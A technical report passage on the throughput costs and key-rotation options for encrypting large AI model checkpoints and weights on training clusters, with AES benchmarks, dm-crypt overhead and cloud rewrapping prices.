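**Operators can disable swap and dumps, or limit them.** Without swap, a host that runs out of memory kills a program instead of slowing down, which could stop the whole training job. Many training clusters run without swap anyway, because one host constantly swapping would delay all the others. If a team needs swap, encrypting the swap partition with a throwaway key gives the same protection against theft and has little downside, because the host never needs the old contents after a reboot.

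Crash dumps are harder to give up, since engineers may have no other way to find out why a run failed after three weeks. A program can mark the memory that holds weights and keys so that Linux leaves it out of the dump but still saves the rest for debugging. This works only for buffers the programmer knows about, and a library may have created others. Writing all dumps to an encrypted directory that few people can read protects any remaining secrets from everyone except root and the engineers who read the dumps.

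**Searching for stray copies.** RAND's second security level calls for control over copies of the weights, and none of the other remedies detects copies made by hand. A simple search can list every file larger than about 1 GB and read its first few kilobytes, where safetensors files have a readable header that makes them easy to recognize. The search puts little load on the drives, so a team could run it on all 1,000 hosts every night, and it would have found the 2 PB the day after the script first ran.

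Finding deleted files takes longer. The search program can look for a few short fragments of the finished model in each drive's raw contents, but reading a 61 TB drive at 10 GB/s takes 1.7 hours. Neither kind of search finds a copy that someone has compressed, rounded to fewer bits or encrypted under another key. Someone with root access can also hide files from a program running on the same host. Searches therefore work best against accidents like the engineer's script. By the time a search finds a copy, an attacker has had some time to take it.

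## What encryption costs in throughput

Encryption can slow a training cluster in four ways. First, running AES on each byte takes processor time. A host that caches ciphertext has to decrypt it on every read, and a host that mounts an encrypted volume does the same work in the kernel. Second, the software around the cipher may copy the data again or hold it in a queue. Third, storage systems can't compress or deduplicate ciphertext, and some fast transfer paths stop working. Fourth, a host can't read anything until its keys arrive.

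### How fast one core encrypts

Recent Intel and AMD server processors have vector instructions, called VAES, that run AES on up to four 16-byte blocks at once. The older AES instructions handle one block at a time. Google's Eric Biggers wrote the Linux code that uses VAES for disk and file encryption. Biggers (2024), in *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs*, reports that it more than doubled the speed of AES-XTS on recent processors. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* describes a similar change, based on his code, to Google's own cryptographic library. These are the rates for one core with 256-bit keys:

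| Processor | AES-XTS, older code | AES-XTS, VAES | AES-GCM, older code | AES-GCM, VAES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD Zen 4 | 4.2 GB/s | 10.9 GB/s | 4.2 GB/s | 10.1 GB/s |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 4.8 GB/s | 12.2 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s | 12.7 GB/s |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | – | – | 5.2 GB/s | 14.0 GB/s |
| AMD Zen 5 | – | – | 7.2 GB/s | 26.4 GB/s |

The two modes run at about the same speed, so a training program loses almost no throughput by choosing the one that detects tampering. Newer server chips are even faster. Biggers (2025) measured 35.2 GB/s for AES-XTS on one thread of a Zen 5 server processor, though with 128-bit keys.

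Whether a host reaches these rates depends on its software. According to Phoronix's *Big Speed Boost For AES-GCM Performance On Intel & AMD CPUs*, the faster AES-XTS code went into Linux 6.10, and the AES-GCM code was due to follow in 6.11. A host with an older kernel probably gets about half the speed from dm-crypt or fscrypt on the same processor. Faster AES-GCM code for AMD's Zen 3 chips came later because they lack the widest vector registers. In *VAES+AVX2 optimized implementation of AES-GCM*, Biggers (2025) reports a gain of up to 74 percent on these chips, and he submitted that code for Linux 6.19. These kernel changes don't affect a training program that encrypts with its own library, which must itself be up to date.

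Throughput also depends on the size of each encrypted piece, because every piece takes a fixed amount of setup time. On Zen 5, BoringSSL's AES-GCM rate falls from 26.4 GB/s for 16 KiB messages to 7.8 GB/s for 512 bytes and 0.5 GB/s for 16 bytes. Chunks of 1 MiB are far larger than the sizes at which setup slows encryption noticeably, but dm-crypt's default 512-byte sectors are small enough to be affected, which is a reason to format a new volume with 4,096-byte sectors.

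The worked example assumes 3 GB/s per core, which is below every rate in the table. The kernel benchmarks encrypt short messages repeatedly, so the data are probably already in the core's cache, whereas a 14 GB shard has to come from main memory, which other programs are also using. A team should replace the assumed figure with one measured on its own hosts, using its own library, chunk size and checkpoint data. Biggers advises against measuring with `cryptsetup benchmark`, the usual tool, because the overhead of calling the kernel hides the speed of a fast cipher. Hosts with Arm processors, such as NVIDIA's Grace, need a separate measurement because they use different AES instructions.

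### Saving a shard and loading a model

When 1,000 hosts write a 14 TB checkpoint in 60 seconds, each host encrypts 0.23 GB/s, which takes about 8 percent of one core. Loading the whole 2 TB model on one host in the same time requires decrypting 33 GB/s, which takes about 11 cores.

| Job on one host | Data | Rate | Cores at 3 GB/s | Cores at 10 GB/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save a shard in 60 seconds | 14 GB | 0.23 GB/s | 0.08 | 0.02 |
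| Save a shard in 15 seconds | 14 GB | 0.93 GB/s | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Load the whole model in 60 seconds | 2 TB | 33 GB/s | 11 | 3.3 |

Each save uses 4.7 seconds of one core's time. At 155 saves a day, that comes to 12 minutes per host, or less than 1 percent of a single core's time. A training server typically has dozens of cores, so the added load would be too small to notice.

A restart after a crash reads the same 14 GB per host, but the accelerators are idle until it finishes. Decrypting on one core after the whole shard has arrived adds 4.7 seconds. At the Llama 3 cluster's rate of almost eight failures a day, that adds up to about 36 seconds of lost training daily. Using sixteen cores would cut the daily loss to a little over two seconds.

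Encryption uses the most CPU when many hosts each load a complete model, as they do when a company starts serving it to users or when a fine-tuning job uses the wasteful start-up script from the caching example. Each host then decrypts 143 times as much data as it encrypts for a checkpoint. If all 1,000 hosts load the model within a minute, they need a total of 11,000 cores for decryption, compared with 78 for encryption when saving a checkpoint.

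A host needs those cores only if the data arrive that fast. To receive 2 TB in a minute, it needs a network connection of at least 267 Gbit/s. Over a 100 Gbit/s connection the download takes 160 seconds, and four or five cores can keep up. If all the hosts download from one store that delivers 200 GB/s, each gets 0.2 GB/s and decryption hardly slows the download. Decryption becomes the bottleneck when the ciphertext is already on fast local drives or in memory.

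A program that decrypts on a single core would take 11 minutes to decrypt 2 TB, no matter how fast the drives are. Most of the risk to throughput comes from software like this. The CryptoTensors prototype would take about 49 minutes at the speed it loaded its largest model into PyTorch. Encrypting the file in separate chunks removes the single-core limit because several cores can decrypt different chunks at once. AES-GCM requires chunks for a 2 TB file anyway, because a single message can't exceed about 69 GB.

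Hosts that share a fast network can split the decryption. Each one decrypts a different 2 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds on one core, and sends the result to the others. Wang and colleagues load checkpoints in a similar way, though for speed rather than secrecy. Each process reads its own part and then collects the rest from the other processes. The weights cross the training network as plaintext unless that network is encrypted, but fully sharded training already sends them this way for every batch. Separate servers that answer users' requests may not share a fast network, in which case each would have to decrypt the whole model.

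### How dm-crypt slowed Cloudflare's disks

The best-known measurement of Linux disk encryption found a large slowdown that had little to do with AES. Cloudflare's *Speeding up Linux disk encryption* (2020) traces the company's unexpectedly slow disks to dm-crypt. To exclude the effects of real drives, the engineers created a 4 GB disk in the memory of an idle server and read and wrote it in 4 KiB requests, with one process sending one request at a time.

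Without encryption, the test read and wrote simultaneously at 1,126 MB/s each. With dm-crypt, each rate fell to about 147 MB/s, more than seven times slower. The engineers checked the cipher first, but it could encrypt about 1,800 MB/s on that server. Two existing dm-crypt tuning options changed the result only to 136 and 166 MB/s. When the engineers asked on the dm-crypt mailing list, someone replied that encryption is "a heavy-weight operation".

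In dm-crypt's source code, a write request could pass through up to four queues before it reached the disk, and a read request through up to three. Developers had added the queues one at a time since 2005, each for a good reason. One kept decryption out of a part of the kernel where it was unsafe. Another sorted writes, which helped the spinning disks still common in 2015. By 2020 the hardware and the rest of the kernel had changed, and several of the reasons no longer applied.

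Cloudflare's engineers wrote a patch that bypassed dm-crypt's queues, along with a small module that made the kernel encrypt immediately instead of queuing the work again. Total throughput rose from 294 to about 640 MB/s, and the delay per request halved. The published rates are enough to estimate where the time went for each 4 KiB request:

| Part of the request | Before the patch | After the patch |
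| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading or writing memory | 1.7 µs | 1.7 µs |
| AES-XTS | 2.1 µs | 2.1 µs |
| Queues and other overhead | 9.4 µs | 2.2 µs |

This split is approximate because the engineers measured the cipher outside dm-crypt. But it suggests that about four-fifths of the time added by encryption was spent outside the cipher, and that the patched version could still be faster. Cloudflare calculated an ideal rate of 696 MB/s, but did so by combining the speed of reads alone with a total for reads and writes. Counting reads and writes throughout gives about 1,000 MB/s.

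Cloudflare confirmed the result in production by comparing the slowest 1 percent of responses from three cache servers: one without encryption, one with ordinary dm-crypt and one with the patch. The server with ordinary dm-crypt was clearly slower, while the patched server's response times were indistinguishable from those of the unencrypted one.

Linux 5.9 added a version of the patch in October 2020, with separate options for reads (DM_CRYPT_NO_READ_WORKQUEUE) and writes (DM_CRYPT_NO_WRITE_WORKQUEUE). In *Dm-crypt Performance*, an article from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, Fischer describes a customer with a fast Samsung drive whose slowdown disappeared after an upgrade from Linux 4.19 to 5.10. He gives no figures, and the upgrade alone doesn't show that the new options were responsible, because an administrator has to turn them on.

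A checkpoint is a much easier load than Cloudflare's test. If a host wrote its 14 GB shard in 4 KiB requests, one at a time, an extra 9.4 µs per request would add 32 seconds. With 1 MiB requests, the same delay would add only 0.13 seconds. The kernel may split large requests, but a program can keep many in progress at once so the waits overlap.

Bypassing the queues could even make a save slower. By default, the queues spread encryption over several cores, but a request that bypasses them is encrypted on the core that submitted it. One thread writing a large file to a fast drive might then be limited to the encryption speed of a single core. A team that uses dm-crypt on its training hosts should test both settings with its own checkpoint writer, because Cloudflare measured its sevenfold slowdown on older code under a different load.

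Extra copying can reduce throughput as much as queuing does. In the CryptoTensors tests, for example, moving data took far longer than encrypting it. A program can avoid some of the extra copying by encrypting each chunk as it copies the chunk from the snapshot into the drive or network buffer, a step it has to do anyway.

### Encrypting while training continues

Saving a checkpoint needs to be fast only if training has to wait for it. Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. Only the optimizer step changes the weights, so a program can write a checkpoint during the next forward and backward passes. Wang and colleagues use this window, which typically accounts for more than 90 percent of the computing time. The next optimizer step waits until the write has finished.

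Their condition for avoiding a delay is:

B ≥ S / (T_F + T_B)

Here B is the write speed, S is the size of the checkpoint, and T_F and T_B are the times for the forward and backward passes. How encryption changes this depends on how the program organizes the work. If it encrypts the whole shard and then writes it, the two times add up:

S / R_enc + S / R_write ≤ T_F + T_B

If it encrypts one chunk while writing the previous one, only the slower stage matters:

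S / min(R_enc, R_write) ≤ T_F + T_B

In the example, a host that encrypts at 3 GB/s and writes at 0.23 GB/s takes 60 seconds to encrypt and write its shard if the two stages overlap, and almost 65 seconds if they don't.

Wang and colleagues estimated the write speed needed to checkpoint at every step without slowing training, for five models with 0.7 to 13 billion parameters. The smallest model needed the highest speed per machine, 2.1 GB/s (34 GB/s across 16 machines). One core encrypting at 3 GB/s could keep up with that. In tests on 128 GPUs, their system saved a checkpoint at every step with less than 5 percent overhead for models from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They did not encrypt the checkpoints, so the result shows how much time is available for encryption but not whether encryption would fit within it.

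Encryption matters more to throughput when the storage code is faster. PyTorch's ordinary save function, running on one GPU, wrote about 0.7 GB/s. That is only about 3 percent of the 24.8 GB/s that a test machine's drives could accept, and much less than one core can encrypt. The same researchers' code reached 10.9 GB/s from a single GPU for 512 MB checkpoints, and encrypting at that speed would take almost four cores at the assumed rate. A team that speeds up its checkpoint writer should therefore measure the encryption again.

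Most large runs save less often and first copy the weights to host memory, as Facebook's system does. A background process then has until the next save, 9.3 minutes in the example, to complete 4.7 seconds of encryption. Eisenman and colleagues already use this interval to quantize the checkpoint, which means storing each number in fewer bits, before sending it to remote storage. Encryption would fit well after quantization, but it would compete for processor cores and memory bandwidth with the programs that prepare training data.

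When a team saves too much data too often, the saves can't finish in the time available. Sun and colleagues tested this by saving at every step on one server with eight GPUs and a Lustre filesystem. Their system still added 11.7 to 20 percent to the training time, and the systems they compared it with took longer. Once saving takes longer than one training step, the next step has to wait, and any encryption time that doesn't overlap with writing then delays training directly.

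Their remedy is to save only the layers that have changed enough since their last save, which proportionally reduces the amount of data to encrypt. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, full checkpoints at every step totaled 180 TB, while the partial checkpoints totaled 1.2 TB. At 3 GB/s, one core would take almost 17 hours to encrypt the full checkpoints and less than seven minutes to encrypt the partial ones. A restart then combines layers saved at different steps, so if the program uses the authenticated context described for application encryption, its trusted record has to list the step at which it last saved each layer. Otherwise, valid layers will fail the check.

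### Compression and deduplication

Losing compression may not matter much for checkpoints. Eisenman and colleagues found that Zstandard, a common compression program, reduced their checkpoints by at most 7 percent. On the example's 1.4 PB archive, that would save at most 98 TB, which is less than two of the 61 TB drives hold.

Those measurements covered recommendation models stored as 32-bit numbers, and language models may compress better. In bf16 weights, the exponent bits, which give each number's rough size, tend to take only a few common values, so a compressor designed for them can shrink them. The low-order bits look almost random in any format.

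If a training program compresses each chunk before encrypting it, the chunks end up different sizes, and the file needs an index of where each one starts. General-purpose compression usually takes more processor time per byte than AES. Quantization shrinks checkpoints much more than general-purpose compression does. Eisenman and colleagues used it to reduce checkpoints to between a quarter and a thirteenth of their original size without losing accuracy, by their strict standard. Because the training program does the quantization itself, encrypting afterward doesn't undo any of the reduction.

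Deduplication means storing identical blocks only once. It saves little space on successive checkpoints of a language model, because training changes nearly every number in the 32-bit weights and optimizer state. It can save much more when several projects keep copies of the same finished model. If 50 projects each keep a copy of the 2 TB weights, a deduplicating store needs only 2 TB. But if each project encrypts its copy under its own data key, the copies no longer have identical blocks and take up 100 TB.

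The easiest solution is to keep one encrypted copy and wrap its data key separately for each project. Convergent encryption instead computes the key from the file's contents, so identical files produce identical ciphertext. But this lets the storage operator see which projects have the same model, and anyone with a copy of a model can check whether it is in the store.

Drive encryption doesn't interfere with compression or deduplication because the storage system does both before the data reach the drive. An object store that encrypts on its own servers can also do both before encrypting. With Lustre's client-side encryption, the servers can't compress or deduplicate the data before encryption because they receive only ciphertext.

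### Direct transfers to GPU memory

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage transfers data directly between a drive or network card and GPU memory, without the usual copy in host memory. The host's processor therefore can't encrypt or decrypt the data on the way.

| Encryption layer | Does the direct path still work? | What does the cipher work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-encrypting drive | Yes | The drive's controller |
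| dm-crypt or fscrypt on the training host | No, if the host's processor encrypts | The training host |
| Lustre or Storage Scale client | No, if the host's processor encrypts | The training host |
| Object store | Yes, if the store supports direct transfers | The storage servers |
| Training application | Yes, but the GPU receives ciphertext | The GPU, or the host after an extra copy |

The answers follow from where each layer encrypts, but a particular product may not support the direct path. When that path isn't available, NVIDIA's library can fall back to ordinary transfers through host memory. The program still works, but more slowly, so a team should measure the transfer rate after turning on encryption.

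With application encryption, a GPU could decrypt the data after it arrives. GPUs can run AES as ordinary code, but the training team would have to add that code to its loader and put the data key in GPU memory. Decrypting on the GPU makes more sense for a company that loads large models all day than for a team that restarts training eight times a day.

Losing the direct path has little effect on saving checkpoints, because a host can easily copy 0.23 GB/s through its memory. The effect is larger for a fast model load at 33 GB/s. The network card writes the ciphertext to memory, the processor reads it and writes back plaintext, and the GPU reads the plaintext, so each byte crosses the memory connection up to four times, for a total of up to 133 GB/s. A modern server can handle that, but other programs on the host may slow down.

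### Network cards and other encryption hardware

Some network cards contain AES circuits, and the protection they provide depends on whether the card encrypts the connection or the storage blocks. Encrypting the connection, with a protocol such as TLS or IPsec, protects the data only until it reaches the storage server, which decrypts it. If the card encrypts storage blocks instead, the server stores ciphertext, and the card decrypts it when the data is read back. Like Lustre's client-side encryption, this protects the data from the storage operator as long as the operator can't get the keys.

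The data already pass through the card, so encrypting them there uses no host CPU time and can preserve the direct path to GPU memory. The storage software has to support this and give the card its keys. Block encryption normally uses AES-XTS, which doesn't let the host detect tampering. An attacker with root can still read decrypted data through the card, as with a self-encrypting drive.

The card saves 8 percent of one core during a checkpoint, which hardly justifies buying it. During a mass load it frees 11 cores on every host, which could make it worthwhile if such loads are frequent.

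Separate accelerators, which require the processor to send data and wait for the result, can be much slower than encrypting on the processor itself. In a June 2025 message about *fscrypt*, Biggers compared the vector code with Intel's QAT, an encryption accelerator in some of its servers. On an Emerald Rapids machine, one core running the vector code encrypted 4 KiB messages at 16,171 MB/s. QAT reached 289 MB/s, slightly less than plain C code that used no AES instructions.

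The accelerator was slow because fscrypt sends one small piece and waits for it to finish before sending the next. Biggers acknowledges that QAT could work on many requests in parallel if they were submitted together, but fscrypt has never worked that way, and he doubts that the gain would be enough. Linux also chose the accelerator automatically, because it uses the cipher implementation with the highest priority, and QAT's driver had a priority of 4,001, against 800 for the vector code. A host with that driver would take 48 seconds to encrypt its 14 GB shard on one thread, instead of less than one second.

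Biggers proposed that fscrypt stop using such drivers. Before blaming encryption for a slow filesystem, administrators can check /proc/crypto, which lists the available implementations and their priorities.

### Waiting for keys

Each key request adds a delay that does not depend on the amount of data. If the key service takes 10 milliseconds to respond, one request for a 14 GB shard makes no visible difference, but a loader that requested a key separately for each of 5,000 tensors, one after another, would wait 50 seconds. The loader can shorten this wait by sending the requests together, or by using one key from the service to unwrap all the others in the file.

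Saving a checkpoint doesn't have to wait for a key, because the training program can generate and wrap the next data key while training continues. On a restart, each host can request its keys as soon as it has its list of shards to load, and read the ciphertext while it waits for them.

Rare delays matter more than the average delay because the cluster waits for its slowest host. Suppose one key request in 1,000 fails and takes five seconds to retry. If each of the 1,000 hosts makes one request, the chance that at least one must retry is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent, so most restarts would take five seconds longer. A second key server and a short retry time help more than a faster average response. With a cloud key service, a burst of requests can also exceed the rate limits described for the object store.

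### Testing a storage cluster with encryption on and off

Moving encryption to the storage servers concentrates the work on fewer machines. If 25 servers receive the example's checkpoint in 60 seconds, each has to encrypt 9.3 GB/s, which takes about three cores at 3 GB/s each. If the system keeps three copies and runs dm-crypt under every drive, it encrypts every copy and needs more than nine cores per server. Those servers also handle network traffic and calculate checksums. Client-side encryption happens before the system makes copies, so it needs 78 cores in total, spread over 1,000 hosts. With self-encrypting drives, the servers' processors do none of the encryption.

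The slowdowns reported for Alluxio and the Graphcore prototype don't transfer well to a training cluster, because a cipher that has no noticeable effect on throughput with slow storage can be the main bottleneck with fast storage. Buyers should ask whether a vendor's throughput figure was measured with encryption on, and at which layer.

It is more reliable to run the same job twice on the same machines, with encryption as the only difference. The test should include a save from all hosts at once during training, a restart, and a load of the full model on many hosts. During the save, the length of each training step matters more than the write speed, because it shows whether encryption is taking processor time from the training job.

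Such a comparison will exaggerate the slowdown from decryption if the files are still in the page cache, as they probably were in the CryptoTensors tests, so the team should clear the caches before each run. Test files full of zeros cause a similar error on storage that compresses data, because the unencrypted files shrink to almost nothing while the encrypted ones don't shrink at all. The team can avoid this by testing with real checkpoints, which it will have plenty of if it already trains models.

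## Changing keys on a petabyte archive

"Key rotation" can mean three things. A team can wrap new data keys under a new wrapping key and leave the old checkpoints alone. It can also rewrap the old data keys, so that it no longer needs the old wrapping key. Or it can re-encrypt the data under new data keys. For the example's archive of 100,000 shards, creating a new wrapping key takes one request, rewrapping takes 100,000 small operations, and re-encryption means reading and writing 1.4 PB. A policy that only requires "annual key rotation" doesn't specify which of these the team has to do.

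### Which leaks each operation answers

Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, in *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption*, write envelope encryption as two equations. With M for the shard, D for its data key and K for the wrapping key, the store keeps:

C = Enc(D, M) and W = Enc(K, D)

C is the 14 GB of ciphertext, and W is the wrapped key of a few dozen bytes. Rewrapping under a new key K′ replaces W with:

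W′ = Enc(K′, Dec(K, W))

Rewrapping leaves the ciphertext (C) and the data key (D) the same, and Everspaugh and colleagues call it arguable whether this truly rotates keys. Re-encryption generates a new data key and replaces both the ciphertext and the wrapped data key (W).

| Operation | Helps if | Doesn't help if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wrapping key for future writes | K leaks, because later checkpoints don't use it | The thief wants checkpoints saved earlier |
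| Rewrapping | K leaks, but the thief hasn't seen the wrapped keys | The thief has already unwrapped the data keys |
| Re-encryption | Data keys leak, but the thief hasn't copied the ciphertext | The thief already has the ciphertext |

Suppose someone steals K from the team's key server but can't yet read the archive. If the team rewraps every data key under a new key and deletes the old wrapped copies, the thief can later break into the store and still find nothing that K can decrypt.

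The wrapped keys for the whole archive take up only a few megabytes, though, while the ciphertext takes up 1.4 PB. A thief with K and brief access to the store could copy all the wrapped keys in seconds, unwrap them elsewhere and come back for the ciphertext months later. Rewrapping wouldn't stop this because the data keys haven't changed. After a wrapping key leaks, a team that can't rule out such access has to re-encrypt the data. Google Cloud similarly advises customers of its on-premises storage to create new keys after a bucket's wrapping key is compromised, then download and re-upload the objects.

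None of the three operations helps against a thief who already has both the ciphertext and its key, because the team can't change the thief's copy. New keys still protect checkpoints saved afterward, but the team should treat the copied ones as stolen.

If someone steals a training host's credential, the team has to revoke its permission to unwrap data keys, because rotating the key in AWS's KMS doesn't end the thief's access. KMS keeps the old versions of a rotated key and automatically uses the right one for any caller with permission. After revoking the permission, the team has to check the logs for data keys the thief unwrapped before the revocation.

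### What cloud key rotation does to stored objects

Rotating a key in a cloud key service normally leaves stored checkpoints unchanged. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* says that rotation does not replace existing data keys, re-encrypt data, or reduce the harm from a compromised data key. Automatic rotation happens once a year by default. AWS keeps the old key material it generated until the customer deletes the entire KMS key.

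Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* shows that the company's services handle rotation differently. Firestore, a database, automatically rewraps its existing data keys after a rotation. Cloud Storage uses the new key version for new objects and leaves existing objects under the version that originally protected them. Some other services keep using the original version even for new data.

Microsoft says that in Azure, the customer's key wraps a root encryption key for the entire storage account. If the customer hasn't fixed a particular key version, Azure checks for a new one once a day and automatically rewraps the root key with it. Microsoft says this doesn't affect performance. Rewrapping is one small operation that puts the whole 1.4 PB under the new wrapping key, but it doesn't change the root key. Customers should wait 24 hours before disabling the old key version.

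Until January 2026, the usual way to give an existing S3 object a different wrapping key was to copy it. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) announced an alternative on January 29, the UpdateObjectEncryption operation. It rewraps the object's data key without moving or re-encrypting the data, as AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* explains. The operation usually finishes in milliseconds whatever the object's size, and it works on archived objects without restoring them.

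| Operation | Effect on an existing 14 GB shard |
| --- | --- |
| Rotating a key in AWS KMS or Google Cloud KMS | None in S3 or Cloud Storage |
| UpdateObjectEncryption in S3 | Rewraps the shard's data key |
| Copying an S3 object under a new key | Re-encrypts the shard |
| Rewrite in Google Cloud Storage | Re-encrypts the shard, as Google describes it |
| New key version in Azure | Rewraps one root key for the whole account |

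UpdateObjectEncryption can move an object from S3's own keys to a KMS key, or from one KMS key to another. It doesn't work on objects that use customer-provided keys (SSE-C) or two-layer encryption. To retire a compromised wrapping key, a team should create a new KMS key and move every object to it, because rotating the existing key would keep the compromised material available for decryption.

The operation could give ransomware groups another way to lock customers out, by wrapping the data keys under a key they control. AWS reduces this risk by accepting only KMS keys from the bucket owner's account unless the customer arranges otherwise. AWS's *UpdateObjectEncryption* also lists the operation under a separate permission, which training hosts don't need.

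Google Cloud Storage has no equivalent for changing a single object's key. The program must rewrite the object under the new key, according to a Google Cloud code sample. Google Cloud's batch jobs can do this for millions or billions of objects.

### The price of rewrapping

AWS's *Update object encryption* says one batch job can handle up to 20 billion objects and select them by their current KMS key. The archive has only 100,000 objects. AWS bills each update as an upload request, which Toor, an executive at the storage company Cloudian, lists at $0.005 per 1,000 in the eastern United States. Batch jobs cost $0.25 each plus $1 per million objects, according to AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page. AWS lists KMS requests at $0.03 per 10,000.

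| Charge for rewrapping 100,000 shards | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Updates | $0.50 |
| Batch job | $0.35 |
| KMS requests, assuming two per shard | $0.60 |
| Total | $1.45 |

AWS adds a small charge if it generates the list of objects. The total would be similar with Google Cloud's key service, since *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists the same rate of $0.03 per 10,000 operations. A team can therefore afford to rewrap after any suspected leak of the wrapping key, even before it knows whether it also has to re-encrypt the data.

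If the training program does the encryption, the team has to rewrap the keys itself. The format described for application encryption stores each shard's wrapped key in the shard's header. S3 can't change a few bytes inside an object, so replacing that key means creating a new 14 GB object. Rewrapping the keys for the whole archive would therefore rewrite all 1.4 PB, even though the data keys would stay the same.

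The team can avoid this by keeping wrapped keys in separate files. One file per checkpoint could hold 1,000 wrapped keys, so rewrapping would replace 100 small files and leave the shards unchanged. A script can use KMS to re-encrypt each wrapped key without receiving the data key in plaintext. Even an external key store limited to 1,800 requests per second could process 100,000 single requests in about a minute.

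Rewrapping keys can cause a restart to reject a valid checkpoint. The trusted record of the latest checkpoint contains a hash of the shard headers, so rewrapping changes the hash if the headers include the wrapped keys. The hash should cover everything in the header except those keys. If someone damages a wrapped key, the shard won't decrypt.

### Re-encrypting 1.4 PB

To re-encrypt a shard, a host reads it, decrypts it with the old data key, encrypts it with a new one and writes the result. The time needed to re-encrypt the archive depends mostly on how much bandwidth the team can spare.

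| Speed in each direction | Time for the whole archive | Time for the bf16 weights alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GB/s | 16 days | 56 hours |
| 10 GB/s | 39 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 200 GB/s | 1.9 hours | 17 minutes |

If the storage system can move only 10 GB/s in total, reading and writing share that rate and the job takes 78 hours. The cipher is a small part of the work. At 3 GB/s per core, decrypting and re-encrypting the archive takes about 260 core-hours, or roughly seven cores running for the full 39 hours.

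The last column of the table assumes that the team keeps only the 200 TB of bf16 weights from the 100 checkpoints and deletes the optimizer state, which is reasonable if nobody will resume training from them. If the archive keeps only the latest 100 checkpoints, the team may also be able to let the old ones expire instead of re-encrypting them. At 155 saves a day, new checkpoints with new data keys replace the whole archive in 15.5 hours, which is faster than re-encrypting it at 10 GB/s. Waiting doesn't work for an archive of milestones from the whole run, because new saves don't replace them.

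If only a few data keys have leaked, the job is smaller still. With one key per shard, replacing each leaked key means rewriting 14 GB, which takes 14 seconds at 1 GB/s.

Request charges depend on how the program splits the shards. With 16 MiB pieces, each shard takes 835 reads and 835 writes. At $0.0004 per 1,000 reads and $0.005 per 1,000 writes, requests for the whole archive cost about $450. With 1 GB pieces, they cost less than $10. If S3 must also contact KMS for every piece, using 16 MiB pieces adds another $500, most of which bucket-level keys would avoid.

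Other charges can be much larger. AWS doesn't charge for transfers between S3 and its other services in the same region, but it charges for data sent elsewhere. Downloading the archive to a cluster outside AWS would cost about $117,000 before any volume discount, at the $0.09 per GB in one of AWS's examples. Infrequent-access and some archive storage classes also have retrieval fees, and even one cent per GB would add $13,000. Those classes have minimum storage periods of 30 to 180 days, so replacing a recent object incurs a charge for the remaining days.

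A program re-encrypting the archive should write each new shard under a temporary name, read it back to check it, record the new key and only then delete the old shard. It should work through the archive a little at a time, because keeping two complete copies would take 2.8 PB. In a bucket with versioning, the program also has to delete the earlier versions, or anyone with the old data keys can still read them.

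### Changing keys in drives and filesystems

Changing the credential on a self-encrypting drive is quick because the drive only rewraps its media encryption key. Changing the media encryption key makes everything on the drive unreadable, so operators must first copy the data elsewhere.

A team with one spare drive can change the keys on the archive's 23 drives in turn. It copies a drive to the spare, checks the copy, replaces the old drive's media encryption key and uses that drive as the next spare. At 5 GB/s, each 61 TB drive takes 3.4 hours and the whole archive takes about 78 hours. A storage system that keeps several copies of everything can instead erase one drive at a time and rebuild its contents from the other copies, although the data have less protection against a failure until the rebuild finishes.

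LUKS lets the administrator change either the passphrase or the volume key without moving the data off the drive. Changing the passphrase takes seconds but leaves the volume key the same, so someone who knows the old passphrase and has an old copy of the header can still recover that key. Changing the passphrase after an administrator leaves the company therefore helps only if that person didn't keep a copy of the header.

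LUKS can also replace the volume key while programs use the volume:

1. The `cryptsetup reencrypt` command generates a new volume key and stores it in the header alongside the old one.
2. It reads a section of the volume, decrypts it with the old key and writes it back under the new key.
3. It records in the header how far it has got. The kernel uses the new key for sections that are finished and the old key for the rest.
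4. When the last section is done, the command removes the old key from the header.

By default, the command also saves checksums for the section in progress, so after a power failure it can identify which sectors already use the new key. At 1 GB/s, re-encrypting a full 61 TB drive takes 17 hours and slows the volume for other users meanwhile, though many drives can run in parallel. For a local drive that holds only fast first copies of checkpoints, it is easier to wait until the store has those checkpoints, then reformat the volume.

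With ZFS and Storage Scale, an administrator can rewrap the stored keys without rewriting the file contents. fscrypt has no wrapped file keys, so changing the master key requires copying every file into a new encrypted directory. For a Lustre filesystem holding the example's archive, that is another 1.4 PB job.

Cloud block volumes have a similar restriction. AWS describes changing a volume's KMS key by copying a snapshot under the new key, creating a volume from the copy and replacing the old volume with it.

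### When the cipher needs a new key

Heavy use is another reason to change a key, besides a leak or a policy. Each use slightly raises the chance of a coincidence that reveals something about the data.

For AES-GCM with random nonces, NIST's limit of 2³² messages works out at about 4.3 billion per key. The chance that q random 12-byte nonces contain a repeat is roughly:

q² / 2⁹⁷

At the limit, this is about one in 8.6 billion. Each chunk is a separate message, so the chunk size determines how much data one key can cover.

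| How the archive uses keys | Messages per key | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One key for 1.4 PB, 1 MB chunks | 1.4 billion | Yes |
| One key for 1.4 PB, 64 KiB chunks | 21 billion | No, about five times over |
| One key per 14 GB shard, 1 MiB chunks | 13,352 | Yes |
| One key per 14 GB shard, 64 KiB chunks | About 214,000 | Yes |

The top row is misleading for a live training run, because the limit applies to every message the key has encrypted, including those in deleted checkpoints. The run writes 2.2 PB a day, so a single key would reach the limit in about two days with 1 MiB chunks, or about three hours with 64 KiB chunks. Using a separate data key for each shard avoids the problem, even if the program doesn't use chunk numbers as nonces.

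A data key that encrypts 21 billion messages is over the limit, but the chance of a repeated nonce is still only about one in 350 million. A repeat would help an attacker forge tags but wouldn't reveal the data key. AWS warns that data keys can become exhausted after millions of messages and that attackers could then discover bits of the key, so it recommends using each data key once or a few times. The warning seems overstated for AES-GCM, but the recommendation takes almost no effort to follow. Wrapping keys encrypt far fewer messages, and AWS says they are almost never used enough to risk exhaustion.

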